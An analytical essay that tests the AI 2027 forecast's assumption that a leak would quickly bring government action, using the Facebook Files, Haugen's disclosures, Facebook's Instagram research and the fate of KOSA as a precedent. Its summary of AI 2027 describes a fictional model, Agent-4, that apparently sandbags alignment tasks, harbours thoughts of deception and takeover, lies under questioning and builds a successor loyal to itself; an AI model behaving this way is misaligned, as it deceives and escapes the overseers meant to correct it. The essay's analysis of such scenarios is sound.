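# The Facebook Files as a precedent: does leaked internal research bring government action?

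## The scenario in which a leak brings the government in

The Facebook Files are a series of articles that The Wall Street Journal began publishing on 13 September 2021. They drew on internal documents from Facebook, the American social media company that also owned Instagram, and described harms that the company's own researchers had found. Some forecasts of advanced AI assume that a similar leak from an AI company would get the government involved within weeks. Governments have had five years to respond to the Facebook leak, so it is one real case for checking that assumption.

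*The Facebook Files* (Horwitz, Wells et al., 2021) reported that Facebook knew "in acute detail" about the flaws in its platforms and had not fixed them, despite congressional hearings and its own pledges. The key source was Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team (Stelter, 2021, *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says*). She first gave her name publicly the month after *The Facebook Files* appeared, in the CBS News television interview *Whistleblower*, which reported that she took the documents when she quit in May 2021. Facebook renamed itself Meta a few weeks after the interview.

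A leak here means the release of internal company material to outsiders without the company's consent. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses what they believe is wrongdoing or danger, either to an authority or to the public. Haugen gave internal material to the newspaper and, as CBS News reported, also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of US stock markets.

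*AI 2027* spells out an AI version of this story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the forecast in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that overtake human researchers while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows close behind. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. It wrote two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down, and said it was aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending either ending. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that its median dates were somewhat later.

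Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, explained how literally to take its details in an interview with Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. On the largest matters, including the pace of progress, misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. It then filled in specifics that it knew to be individually improbable. So it is fair to hold the group to its broader claim that the government gets deeply involved, but not to a newspaper story in October 2027. It is also fair to ask whether a leak could plausibly bring the government in, as it does in the scenario.

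### From the first contract to the memo

The government in this story learns about OpenBrain through defense contracts and from the company itself, not from the press. In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its unreleased model, Agent-2, to defense and national security officials, because the executive branch is by then nearly the only actor that could stop the company and would be unhappy to find out on its own. One official raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President declines and instead adds security requirements to the defense contract. Chinese spies steal the model anyway, and the White House then places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

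By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance. The company takes the opportunity to sideline or fire some foreigners, people with suspect politics and "AI safety sympathizers". It fears that the sympathizers might become whistleblowers. In August the White House has OpenBrain employees wiretapped to protect research secrets. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue and agrees with the company on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters.

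Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The evidence for this is indirect. When OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which is odd unless the unaltered model was trying to do those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover that its work doesn't explain. The alignment researchers report these findings in an internal memo and ask to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. Management hesitates because each finding has an innocent explanation and DeepCent is only two months behind.

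### October 2027

A whistleblower then gives the memo to The New York Times. The AI Futures Project gives the story the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also covers the model's bioweapons knowledge, its persuasiveness and its ability to automate most white-collar jobs. The public had not heard of Agent-4 but already distrusted AI (OpenBrain's net approval was minus 35% in July), and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash. A fifth of Americans now say AI is the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

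A year of surprises had already made the White House nervous before the leak. It worries about misalignment, the power of a private company, and lost jobs. It amends the existing defense contract to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body that includes several government employees alongside OpenBrain's leadership. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after the company's employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

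The worried researchers ask this committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The story splits at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

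The leak, the backlash and the committee are the same in both endings, so the scenario does not show that a whistleblower going to the press is enough to make the government stop the AI. In the race ending, they achieve very little. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 carries on and builds a successor loyal to itself. The narrator judges that by the end of December, humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control.

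Even the slowdown vote does not shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain first cuts the channel through which Agent-4's half a million copies share thoughts, so they have to write to one another in English. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question older versions of the model in isolation and catch them telling contradictory lies. Only this evidence persuades the company's leaders to switch Agent-4 off, and according to a footnote, they still enlist its help in training the replacement. Development continues throughout, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. In this scenario, the leak helps bring about, at best, a delay of about four months and a safer design.

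Lifland also gives the leak a small part when he retells the scenario to Filan. He describes the warning signs, the committee and the vote, then adds as an aside that there was "also pressure" because someone had quit and leaked the memo.

### What the story takes for granted

The scenario's boldest assumption is its speed. The article, subpoenas, committee and vote all fall in one chapter, headed October 2027. The two endings then give slightly different timelines. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has "just spent October" training a less capable model, which puts the vote and the interrogations in the same month. The race ending, in its November chapter, places the committee's decision "months ago". Either way, the scenario allows only weeks, or at most a couple of months, between publication and a binding decision.

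Such speed is conceivable because creating the committee takes neither an act of Congress nor a court order. The White House already has a contract with the company and needs only the company's agreement to change it, and the company badly wants to stay on good terms with the White House. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, likewise concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that progress this fast would leave no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. He expected company insiders to decide the outcome, and though he supposed the national security state would have a chance to object, he didn't think it was likely to. He presented this as his personal view, and it fits poorly with the scenario, in which officials join the committee partly because they fear misalignment.

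Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted an earlier step in the scenario, the public reaction to the leak. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), his chapter-by-chapter response, he granted that the headline might appear but predicted that serious people would call the newspaper hyperbolic, the company's public relations department would offer a calmer account, and other political news would crowd the story out. Unlike *AI 2027*, he took the 20% figure as a sign that most of the public still would not take AI seriously. He did find an oversight committee plausible, and he thought that reports of a Chinese lead might push the White House to start coercing the AI companies into a joint project even without a leak.

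If officials were already frightened, already under contract with the company and already watching China, they might have formed some kind of committee without the leak. The whistleblower could then be credited only with adding public pressure and perhaps changing the date. The group's July 2026 follow-up, a plan for how the United States ought to act, relies on a different trigger. As Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a series of "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model, convinces the government that events are spiraling out of control. He adds that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding to an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) that lasted only a year or two.

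### Five links

A leak affects a company only if five separate steps all succeed.

1. **The leak is believed.** Officials and the public have to accept that the documents are genuine and mean what the leaker thinks they mean. OpenBrain's memo is circumstantial, and the company's own experts dispute it.
2. **It draws attention.** People can believe a story and forget it by the weekend. The scenario has a massive backlash at this point, and Harms has a distracted public.
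3. **A body with power takes it up.** In the scenario Congress and the White House both do, and only the White House gets anywhere.
4. **That body binds the company.** Here the means is an amended contract and a committee on which the company's own leaders hold seats.
5. **It does so in time.** The committee meets while humans can still switch Agent-4 off. A few months later its vote would have been worth nothing.

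Listing the steps separately guards against the common mistake of concluding that the whole scenario is likely because each step is. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The fourth link needs the most care, because many government responses to a scandal don't require anyone to change anything. Binding action means a statute in force, a court order, a settlement or an agency order that a company must obey. The responses can be roughly ranked by how binding they are.

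| Response | What it does to the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Embarrasses it in public | Haugen tells a Senate committee in October 2021 that Facebook puts profit before safety |
| Inquiry | Makes it hand over documents or testimony | Congress subpoenas OpenBrain's executives |
| Lawsuit | Makes it defend itself, with a risk of losing | A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues a platform under consumer protection law |
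| Binding order | Requires a particular change in conduct | The White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further |
| Statute | Sets a lasting rule, if the law is aimed at companies at all | Congress, in the slowdown ending, votes payments for displaced workers, which ask nothing of OpenBrain |
| Order to stop | Ends the activity | The President, in the slowdown ending, effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies |

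A government can skip steps on this ladder, and its most severe action may target companies other than the one that had the leak. The shutdown in the last row targets OpenBrain's competitors. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to give OpenBrain their computing power and protect its lead over China. This goes smoothly only because the rival chief executives agree not to sue and get places in the merged project.

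The Oversight Committee doesn't fit any of the rungs. A contract can constrain a company as tightly as an order does, but the company has to consent to it, and here the government gains seats on the committee without any power to command the company. In the comparison with Facebook, slow action by Congress or the courts would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast bypasses both. Evidence about how readily the executive branch turns public alarm into control over a company would be much more informative.

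### What one case can test

A single precedent can show that a step between a leak and government action can fail, or that it can succeed. If the public believed the Facebook documents and Congress took them up, but no federal statute followed, then belief and attention do not guarantee a statute. The precedent also shows how long steps take. For a step the government completed, we can measure the time from the first article to completion. For a step it has not completed, the time so far is only a minimum, since the step might still come next year or never. If the same kind of step took years in the Facebook case, a forecast that depends on every step happening within weeks requires an explanation. There may be one, since an AI company under a defense contract differs from a social network.

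One case can't establish how often such leaks lead to binding action. Someone who initially considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would lower their best estimate from a half to a third after seeing one leak fail to bring such action. The range that holds 95% of the probability would still run from about 1% to about 84%.

The Facebook leak is also a selected case, because people remember it for being large, well documented and on the front page, and leaks that nobody noticed do not become precedents. It is therefore better evidence about the later links than about the first two, where a leak this famous was almost certain to succeed. Its effects are also hard to separate from other causes. Legislators and regulators already had disputes with Facebook before September 2021, much as the fictional White House was already worried about OpenBrain, so a lawsuit or law that came after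 the leak was not necessarily caused by it. Each response needs to be traced back to see whether the documents started it, sped it up or were merely quoted in it.

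## What Haugen disclosed and how strong the evidence was

Haugen began preparing the leak about nine months before it became public. *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a New York Times column by Ben Smith reprinted in Deccan Herald, reports that in early December 2020 she met Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal, on a hiking trail in Oakland, California. She had contacted him on the day Facebook dissolved her team, Civic Integrity. She later told Horwitz that she took the move as a sign that the company would not fix its problems without outside help, in a conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022) in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*.

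In the spring of 2021, Haugen learned that Facebook would not let her keep working from Puerto Rico, where she had moved for her health. She had about a month to come back or leave the company. Horwitz flew out, and she spent her last three weeks searching Facebook's internal network for material far outside her own job. She had never worked on Instagram, for example, but she opened a slideshow that its leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Horwitz said he could not ask her to take particular documents, but his questions showed her what the public would want to know. According to him, almost every morning she expected Facebook to catch her.

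Reporters' counts of the leaked material differ. Pascual (2026) gave a figure of 21,000 internal documents in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, an interview for El País. Harvard's copy held roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, while Gizmodo counted more than 1,300 documents. The 21,000 figure is most likely a count of photographs. As Cameron and Wodinsky explained in *Hey Kid, Wanna See Some Leaked Facebook Docs*, most if not all of the files were phone pictures of a computer screen, so one long slide deck could account for dozens of images.

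Haugen told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that she copied so much because she had to "get out enough that no one can question that this is real" (Snopes, 2021). She succeeded in showing that the documents were real. Facebook disputed what they meant, but it published two of them itself within 16 days of the first article.

### From one newspaper to a consortium

Haugen's lawyers came from Whistleblower Aid, which John Tye founded after being a whistleblower himself. Tye told Angwin, a journalist at The Markup, that his first advice to Haugen was to file disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that she hesitated. The lawyers told her she could not stay anonymous. Facebook's systems recorded who had opened each file, so the company would identify her as soon as the Journal asked it for comment, and could then introduce her to the public on its own terms. In August she decided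 to come forward herself.

She also went to Congress. The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), a guide for insiders, uses her as an example of someone who chose offices that already focused on technology oversight, including those of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, who led the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee. Senator Blumenthal's office confirmed in *Blumenthal and Blackburn to Hold Hearing with Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) that she had given both offices information.

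That cooperation may have begun before publication. In August the two senators wrote to Zuckerberg asking for Facebook's internal research on young people's mental health, which was what she had copied. The letter suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone had told them what to ask for. Zuckerberg had told a congressional hearing in March that he believed the company had studied its effects on children, and the senators could have followed that up without an inside source.

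| Date in 2021 | Days since first article | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 0 | The Journal reports on special treatment for prominent users |
| 14 September | 1 | The Journal reports on Instagram and teenage girls |
| 26 September | 13 | Facebook publishes its reply |
| 27 September | 14 | Facebook pauses its plan for an Instagram for children |
| 29 September | 16 | Facebook gives two slide decks to Congress and publishes them |
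| 3 October | 20 | Haugen names herself on *60 Minutes* |
| 5 October | 22 | Haugen testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 7 October | 24 | Haugen offers the documents to 17 more US news outlets |
| 22 October | 39 | The first stories from the wider group appear |

The order of events gave each participant a reason to pay attention. The Journal had exclusive access to the material, which justified months of work and 11 major articles. Haugen then identified herself as the source in a television interview, and she testified before senators two days later. The wider release gave the Journal's competitors material of their own, so they no longer had to follow its reporting. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, this group of news outlets worked from the redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers had provided to Congress.

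The staging also made it harder for Facebook to end the story with a single rebuttal. The company published its reply on 26 September and its annotated slides on 29 September, then had to deal with a new interview on 3 October. In *AI 2027*, the whistleblower has one memo, and Max Harms worried that a calm corporate statement and other political news would bury a single alarming article. Staging the disclosures is a practical answer to that worry.

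The way Haugen released the documents caused problems. Deccan Herald reports that Journal editors left the 7 October call early after learning that their source was sharing the material with competitors. The wider group's embargo broke down a few days before the agreed date. The Journal's conservative editorial page questioned Haugen's motives over the involvement of Bill Burton, a Democratic communications executive, and a Facebook executive suggested that the embargo was part of an orchestrated campaign. Smith found nothing to support the suspicion, and Haugen's lawyer Lawrence Lessig said that he brought Burton in only after the Journal had begun its reporting.

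It is hard to know how much of the attention came from the staged release and how much from the documents, since nobody can rerun the leak as a single data dump. But the preparation took time. Haugen recalled that Horwitz had promised to start publishing within a month to six weeks of her departure in May, and the Journal took four months. A forecast that counts from the first article leaves out this preparation, and an insider who believes that an AI system will soon be beyond control may not have nine months to prepare.

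### Special treatment and angry posts

The first article was about cross-check, or XCheck, a program that began as quality control for decisions about high-profile accounts. The article's headline, as listed in *The Facebook Papers* (Hendrix, 2021), contrasted Facebook's claim that its rules applied to everyone with a "secret elite" that was exempt. By 2020 the program covered at least 5.8 million users, some of whom escaped normal enforcement altogether. In 2019, for instance, a famous footballer posted nude photographs of a woman who had accused him of rape, and they stayed up for more than a day.

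Facebook's own documents described a program that exempted some users, so this finding doesn't depend on a survey or a statistical inference.

A second group of documents concerned the News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each Facebook user sees. In 2018, to reverse a decline in comments and original posts, Facebook changed the ranking to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave more weight to reshared material. For about three years the company also scored emoji reactions, including the angry face, at five times the value of a like, so a post that angered a few people could score higher from reactions than one that many more people liked.

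Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were much more likely to be toxic, polarizing, false or low-quality. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2019. Employees also proposed broader changes to the ranking, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg rejected some because he worried that people would use Facebook less. The documents are good evidence of what the staff had noticed and how management responded, but weaker evidence that the formula made society angrier, because political conflict had many other causes in those years.

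Haugen was most concerned about countries where Facebook is practically the whole internet and where it spent the least on safety. She told Horwitz, in a conversation that Hendrix transcribed, that teenage mental health was just the part that "landed" in the United States. The American public and its senators concentrated on Instagram, so the strength of the leaked evidence depends heavily on a few slide decks about teenage girls.

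### Who the Instagram researchers asked

The most famous sentence in the leak comes from a slide headed "But, we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", part of a deck that Facebook's researchers shared internally in November 2019. Marsden (2021) reports in *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* that the underlying survey covered 22,410 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. The slide's "1 in 3" figure is based on far fewer people.

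Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the version with the company's comments, explains how the sample shrank. The respondents were Instagram users aged from 13 to over 65. The survey covered 22 "hard life moments", such as loneliness, family stress and dissatisfaction with one's body, and asked each person whether they had experienced six of them, chosen at random, in the past 30 days. These first questions were not about Instagram. People who answered yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

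Fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries reached the questions on body image. "One in three" refers to a third of those girls, or fewer than 50 people, not a third of all teenage girls on Instagram. If half of all teenage girls were unhappy with their bodies, for example, the same answers would imply that about one in six teenage girls felt worse because of Instagram.

The number is imprecise even for girls with body image problems. A random sample of 150 would put the true figure between about 25% and 40%, with 95% confidence. Facebook's sample was not random and its researchers did not adjust for who chose to respond, so the uncertainty is larger.

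The figures on suicidal thoughts come from another slide deck, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" of October 2019. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) reconstructed the study from its slides. Instagram's researchers surveyed 1,221 American and 1,282 British teenagers online, held focus groups of about two hours with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles, and followed up with eight of them by video call. Fitton and colleagues found gaps in the methods, including no explanation of how some bar charts merged the answers to two questions.

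*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported from this survey that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook's annotations to the second deck show that those percentages left out everyone who said that none of their problems had started on the app. According to the company, this exclusion alone roughly doubled the percentages. Facebook said that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or 16 people, had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram, but 16 out of some 2,500 is closer to 0.6%.

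Both ways of counting are legitimate, for different purposes. A doctor treating suicidal teenagers would want to know how many of them blame Instagram, while someone estimating the danger to an average user would want that number as a share of all teenagers. Sixteen people are too few to estimate either figure precisely.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), responded to the Journal in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, arguing that the newspaper had left out favorable findings. The body image slide covered 12 problems, and on 11 of them more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. The table shows the results she reported for five of the problems. For the last two rows she reported only the first two columns, so the third column is the remainder.

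| Problem reported by teenage girls | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Raychoudhury had several other objections. She complained that the Journal had not made explicit that the "one in three" applied only to girls who already had body image problems. The slide blaming Instagram for rising anxiety and depression relied on the 40 focus group participants, who were recruited because they were struggling. Eight in ten American teenagers in the survey said that Instagram made them feel better about themselves or made no difference. Researchers had used shorthand in the slide headlines because they were writing for colleagues who knew the limits of the research. Above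 all, the studies recorded only what users believed about Instagram, without measuring its effects on them.

Most of this is correct. People are often wrong about what causes their moods, and a survey of only Instagram users can't show how they would have felt without the app. Marsden, a psychologist with no obvious stake in defending the company, likewise called the studies opinion polls and said they were not the "smoking gun" that media reports described.

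The complaint about the Journal is less convincing. Wells and colleagues did write that the "one in three" slide summarized research on girls "who experience the issues", and they quoted a later presentation in which 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram worsened bad feelings they already had about their bodies. They also wrote that, according to the research, the effects were manageable for most teenagers, though the headline was much blunter than the article.

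Facebook warned readers not to draw causal conclusions from the deck, then used it in its own defense to argue that Instagram helps. If the answers of fewer than 150 girls are too weak to show that Instagram harms body image, so are answers from the same survey as evidence that it relieves loneliness. Fewer than 200 respondents of all ages answered the follow-up on suicide and self-injury, so the reassuring 38% in the table must be based on only some of them.

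The objection about small samples doesn't apply to everything in the leak. According to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by the campaign group Fairplay, the Journal eventually published six internal studies on teenagers. Facebook's annotations dealt with two of them. Marsden lists a February 2021 study of appearance and social comparison that surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. Wells and colleagues report that some of the 2021 surveys matched people's answers to Facebook's records of how long they had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there. This is better than asking people to remember, but it still can't show whether Instagram makes people unhappy or unhappy people use Instagram more.

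The leak did describe one experiment, in which Facebook tested hiding the number of likes on posts. Teenagers had said that like counts made them anxious, but the test found no change in their overall well-being. Executives still released the option to hide likes in May 2021, after arguing that the press and parents would welcome it.

### What one slide can prove

Internal documents could support three separate claims: that Instagram harmed teenagers, that Facebook believed it did, and that Facebook told the public something different from what it knew. People arguing about the leak often conflated these claims. The "one in three" slide is stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

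The slide is weak proof of harm. It shows that some girls who disliked their bodies thought Instagram made this worse. Their accounts are some evidence and a reason to investigate, particularly because body image stands out so clearly from the other problems in the same survey. But to show that Instagram was the cause, researchers would need to compare these girls with similar girls who used it less.

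Outside researchers have since made many such comparisons, and they still disagree. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) present seven lines of evidence that social media is not reasonably safe for children. The most direct evidence about cause comes from experiments in which people cut back their use, and from natural experiments, which use events that changed some people's access but not others'. Another line is corporate documents, so the outside case includes the leaked research itself.

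More of that research has become public since 2021. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, announces a catalog of 31 internal Meta studies that came out through whistleblowers or litigation. The catalog includes an experiment designed to test causation, from which Meta's researchers concluded that social media harms mental health. If this description is accurate, the objection that Facebook's research could not show causation was fair for the 2019 slides but does not apply to all of the company's research.

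Sceptics such as the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski read the outside research differently and have doubted that social media does much damage. Jonathan Haidt's website lists recent papers attacking a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) by Ferguson and three studies by Vuorre and Przybylski. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* adds that defenders of the companies usually cite an essay in Nature that denies there is good evidence of causation. Haidt and his co-authors think the sceptics are wrong, but the number of rebuttals suggests that researchers have not settled the question.

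Part of the disagreement is about averages, because a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a large number of children. If social media lowered the well-being of 5% of teenagers by half a standard deviation, a substantial drop, and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations. In many studies, researchers would miss an effect that small or call it trivial. The evidence that some vulnerable teenagers are harmed is stronger than the evidence that social media explains national trends in depression, and the leaked slides are relevant only to the first claim.

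Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,391 parents and their teenagers and found that 55% of the parents were extremely or very concerned about the mental health of teenagers today, compared with 35% of the teenagers. Politicians can respond to that concern without waiting for researchers to agree.

The slide is better evidence of what Facebook believed. Facebook's researchers wrote "we make" for colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate the company's guilt. Facebook replied that this was shorthand, which is plausible for one headline, but the researchers returned to the subject in five presentations over 18 months. Wells and colleagues reported that top executives had reviewed the work and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. Even in its annotations, Facebook accepted that body image and social comparison were important problems that should shape its products.

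"Facebook believed" can still mislead, because people within a company can disagree. Some Instagram researchers told the Journal that they struggled to make colleagues appreciate how serious the findings were. The documents show that researchers reached a worrying conclusion and that management had heard it, but not that Zuckerberg agreed. He had told the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that he found the research literature contradictory.

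The claim about public statements depends only on the slide, its date and what executives said afterwards, not on the science. In March 2021, 16 months after the deck, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research "we've seen" suggested that connecting with other people through social apps can benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August, Facebook answered the senators' request for its research with a six-page letter but provided none of the studies, which it called proprietary.

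None of these statements was plainly false. Zuckerberg's fits the 11 problems on which more girls reported help than harm, and Mosseri's could be true of the average user. But the executives left out the bad results when people asked about exactly that subject. Similarly, when Instagram staff briefed Haidt at headquarters in January 2020 about their efforts to protect teenagers, he said they never suggested that they had research showing a problem.

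The slide is better evidence that Facebook had withheld something than that Instagram harmed teenagers, the claim that mattered most to parents. Small samples and self-reports are good objections to the claim about harm, but they barely affect the evidence of withholding, which is why the documents could still be useful in court years later. OpenBrain's memo in *AI 2027* is similar. Noise experiments and suspicious internal activity may not prove that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the memo would prove that the company's own researchers had warned it, and that might be enough for a government deciding whether to trust the company.

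### What Facebook gave up in the first weeks

Facebook made its clearest concession 14 days after the first article, when Mosseri paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Zuckerberg had defended the plan to Congress in March, and state attorneys general had already objected to it. On 14 September, Wells and colleagues reported that Mosseri said it was still being developed. Months of opposition had not stopped the project before the Journal's reports, so the leak very likely determined the timing of the pause, though the earlier opposition probably made the plan easier to abandon.

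Two days after the pause, Facebook gave Congress the two annotated decks, the day before a hearing with its head of safety. The month before, it had refused to give the senators such research. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions, also said it would look into cross-check.

These responses were as fast as anything in *AI 2027*, but no authority had ordered them. Facebook could restart the children's app whenever it liked, and it lost no users by pausing a product that did not yet exist. The features its researchers had identified as most harmful were central to the existing app, which about 22 million American teenagers opened every day. These features included the constant display of other people's best moments and the Explore page of recommended posts. Forcing the company to change them would take a law, a regulator or a court.

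## Attempts to legislate in Congress and California

Haugen testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee 22 days after the first article, giving Congress its first chance to write such a law. Five years later, Congress still had not passed the main bill that grew out of her testimony. California passed its own law in about a year but did not enforce any of it before April 2026.

### The hearings of 2021

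In her testimony on 5 October 2021, Haugen asked Congress to make Facebook share data with outside researchers and to set up a federal oversight body where people who had worked on social media systems could check the companies' claims. She favored raising the minimum age for social media from 13 to 16 or 18. She also wanted Congress to amend Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. She argued that Facebook should be liable for promoting posts because it has complete control over which ones its software promotes, though only limited control over what people write. She opposed breaking up the company because she expected the separate companies to keep ranking posts in the same way.

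Senators of both parties welcomed Haugen. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, addressed Zuckerberg directly, saying that "Congress will be taking action". Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called Haugen the catalyst for that action. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, expected Americans to look back in 20 years and ask what they had been thinking. These remarks did not commit any of the senators to a particular bill.

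Haugen testified to the House on 1 December, 79 days after the first article. The hearing was about Section 230, the law that generally prevents people from suing a platform over what another user posted or for taking a post down in good faith. Members of both parties wanted to change it. Democrats wanted to weaken the protection for posts that stay up. Frank Pallone of New Jersey and three colleagues had proposed making a platform liable if it knowingly or recklessly recommended material that contributed to severe injury. Republicans believed that the big platforms were suppressing conservative opinions, so they wanted to weaken the protection for taking posts down.

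The Democratic bill would have pushed companies to remove more posts, while the Republican proposal would have pushed them to remove fewer. Nearly everyone at the hearing could therefore favor reform, but neither version had much chance of getting the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and neither became law.

A good argument for leaving Section 230 as it is is that a site with millions of new posts a day can't check each one, and if it were liable for them all, it would delete anything that drew a complaint. The argument for changing it is that Congress wrote the law in the days of message boards, and choosing which posts to push to a 14-year-old is the company's own act. Haugen urged caution at the House hearing, citing the last time Congress had narrowed the law, in 2018, to fight sex trafficking. She said prosecutors had rarely used the change, and human rights advocates could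 explain how it had endangered vulnerable people.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The main bill to follow the leak, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), targeted how platforms design their products and left Section 230 unchanged. TechYes' *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024) traces the bill's origin to the autumn of 2021, when the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Haugen, Mosseri and Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis. Blackburn and Blumenthal, the two senators whose offices had received information from Haugen, introduced KOSA in February 2022 after months of hearings. Their involvement makes the link between the leak and the bill very clear.

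| Date | Time since first article | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 5 months | Blackburn and Blumenthal introduce KOSA |
| 30 July 2024 | 2 years 10 months | The Senate passes it, 91–3 |
| January 2025 | 3 years 3 months | The Congress ends without a House vote, and the bill lapses |
| 14 May 2025 | 3 years 8 months | The sponsors introduce a new version |
| 29 June 2026 | 4 years 9 months | The House passes its own package, without a duty of care, 267–117 |
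| 5 August 2026 | 4 years 10 months | The Senate Commerce Committee approves KOSA |
| Autumn 2026 | 5 years | One senator blocks quick passage in the full Senate |

Senate leaders like to pass popular bills by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but lets any one senator object. In July 2024, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had co-written Section 230, objected to the bill, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024). Paul remarked that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was free to bring it to the floor. Schumer did so within weeks, and only Paul, Wyden and Mike Lee of Utah voted against it.

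The House never voted on that bill. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in December 2024 that lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. He also reportedly called the bill overbroad. The bill expired when that Congress ended the following month, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

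House leaders then put together an alternative. In December 2025 a subcommittee held a hearing on 19 bills about children online. *The House Throws Spaghetti at the Wall*, by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, described the collection as messy and haphazard. By March the full committee had merged 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, reached a deal with Pallone, its senior Democrat. A week later the House passed the resulting bill under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill got 267 of 384 votes, 11 more than it needed.

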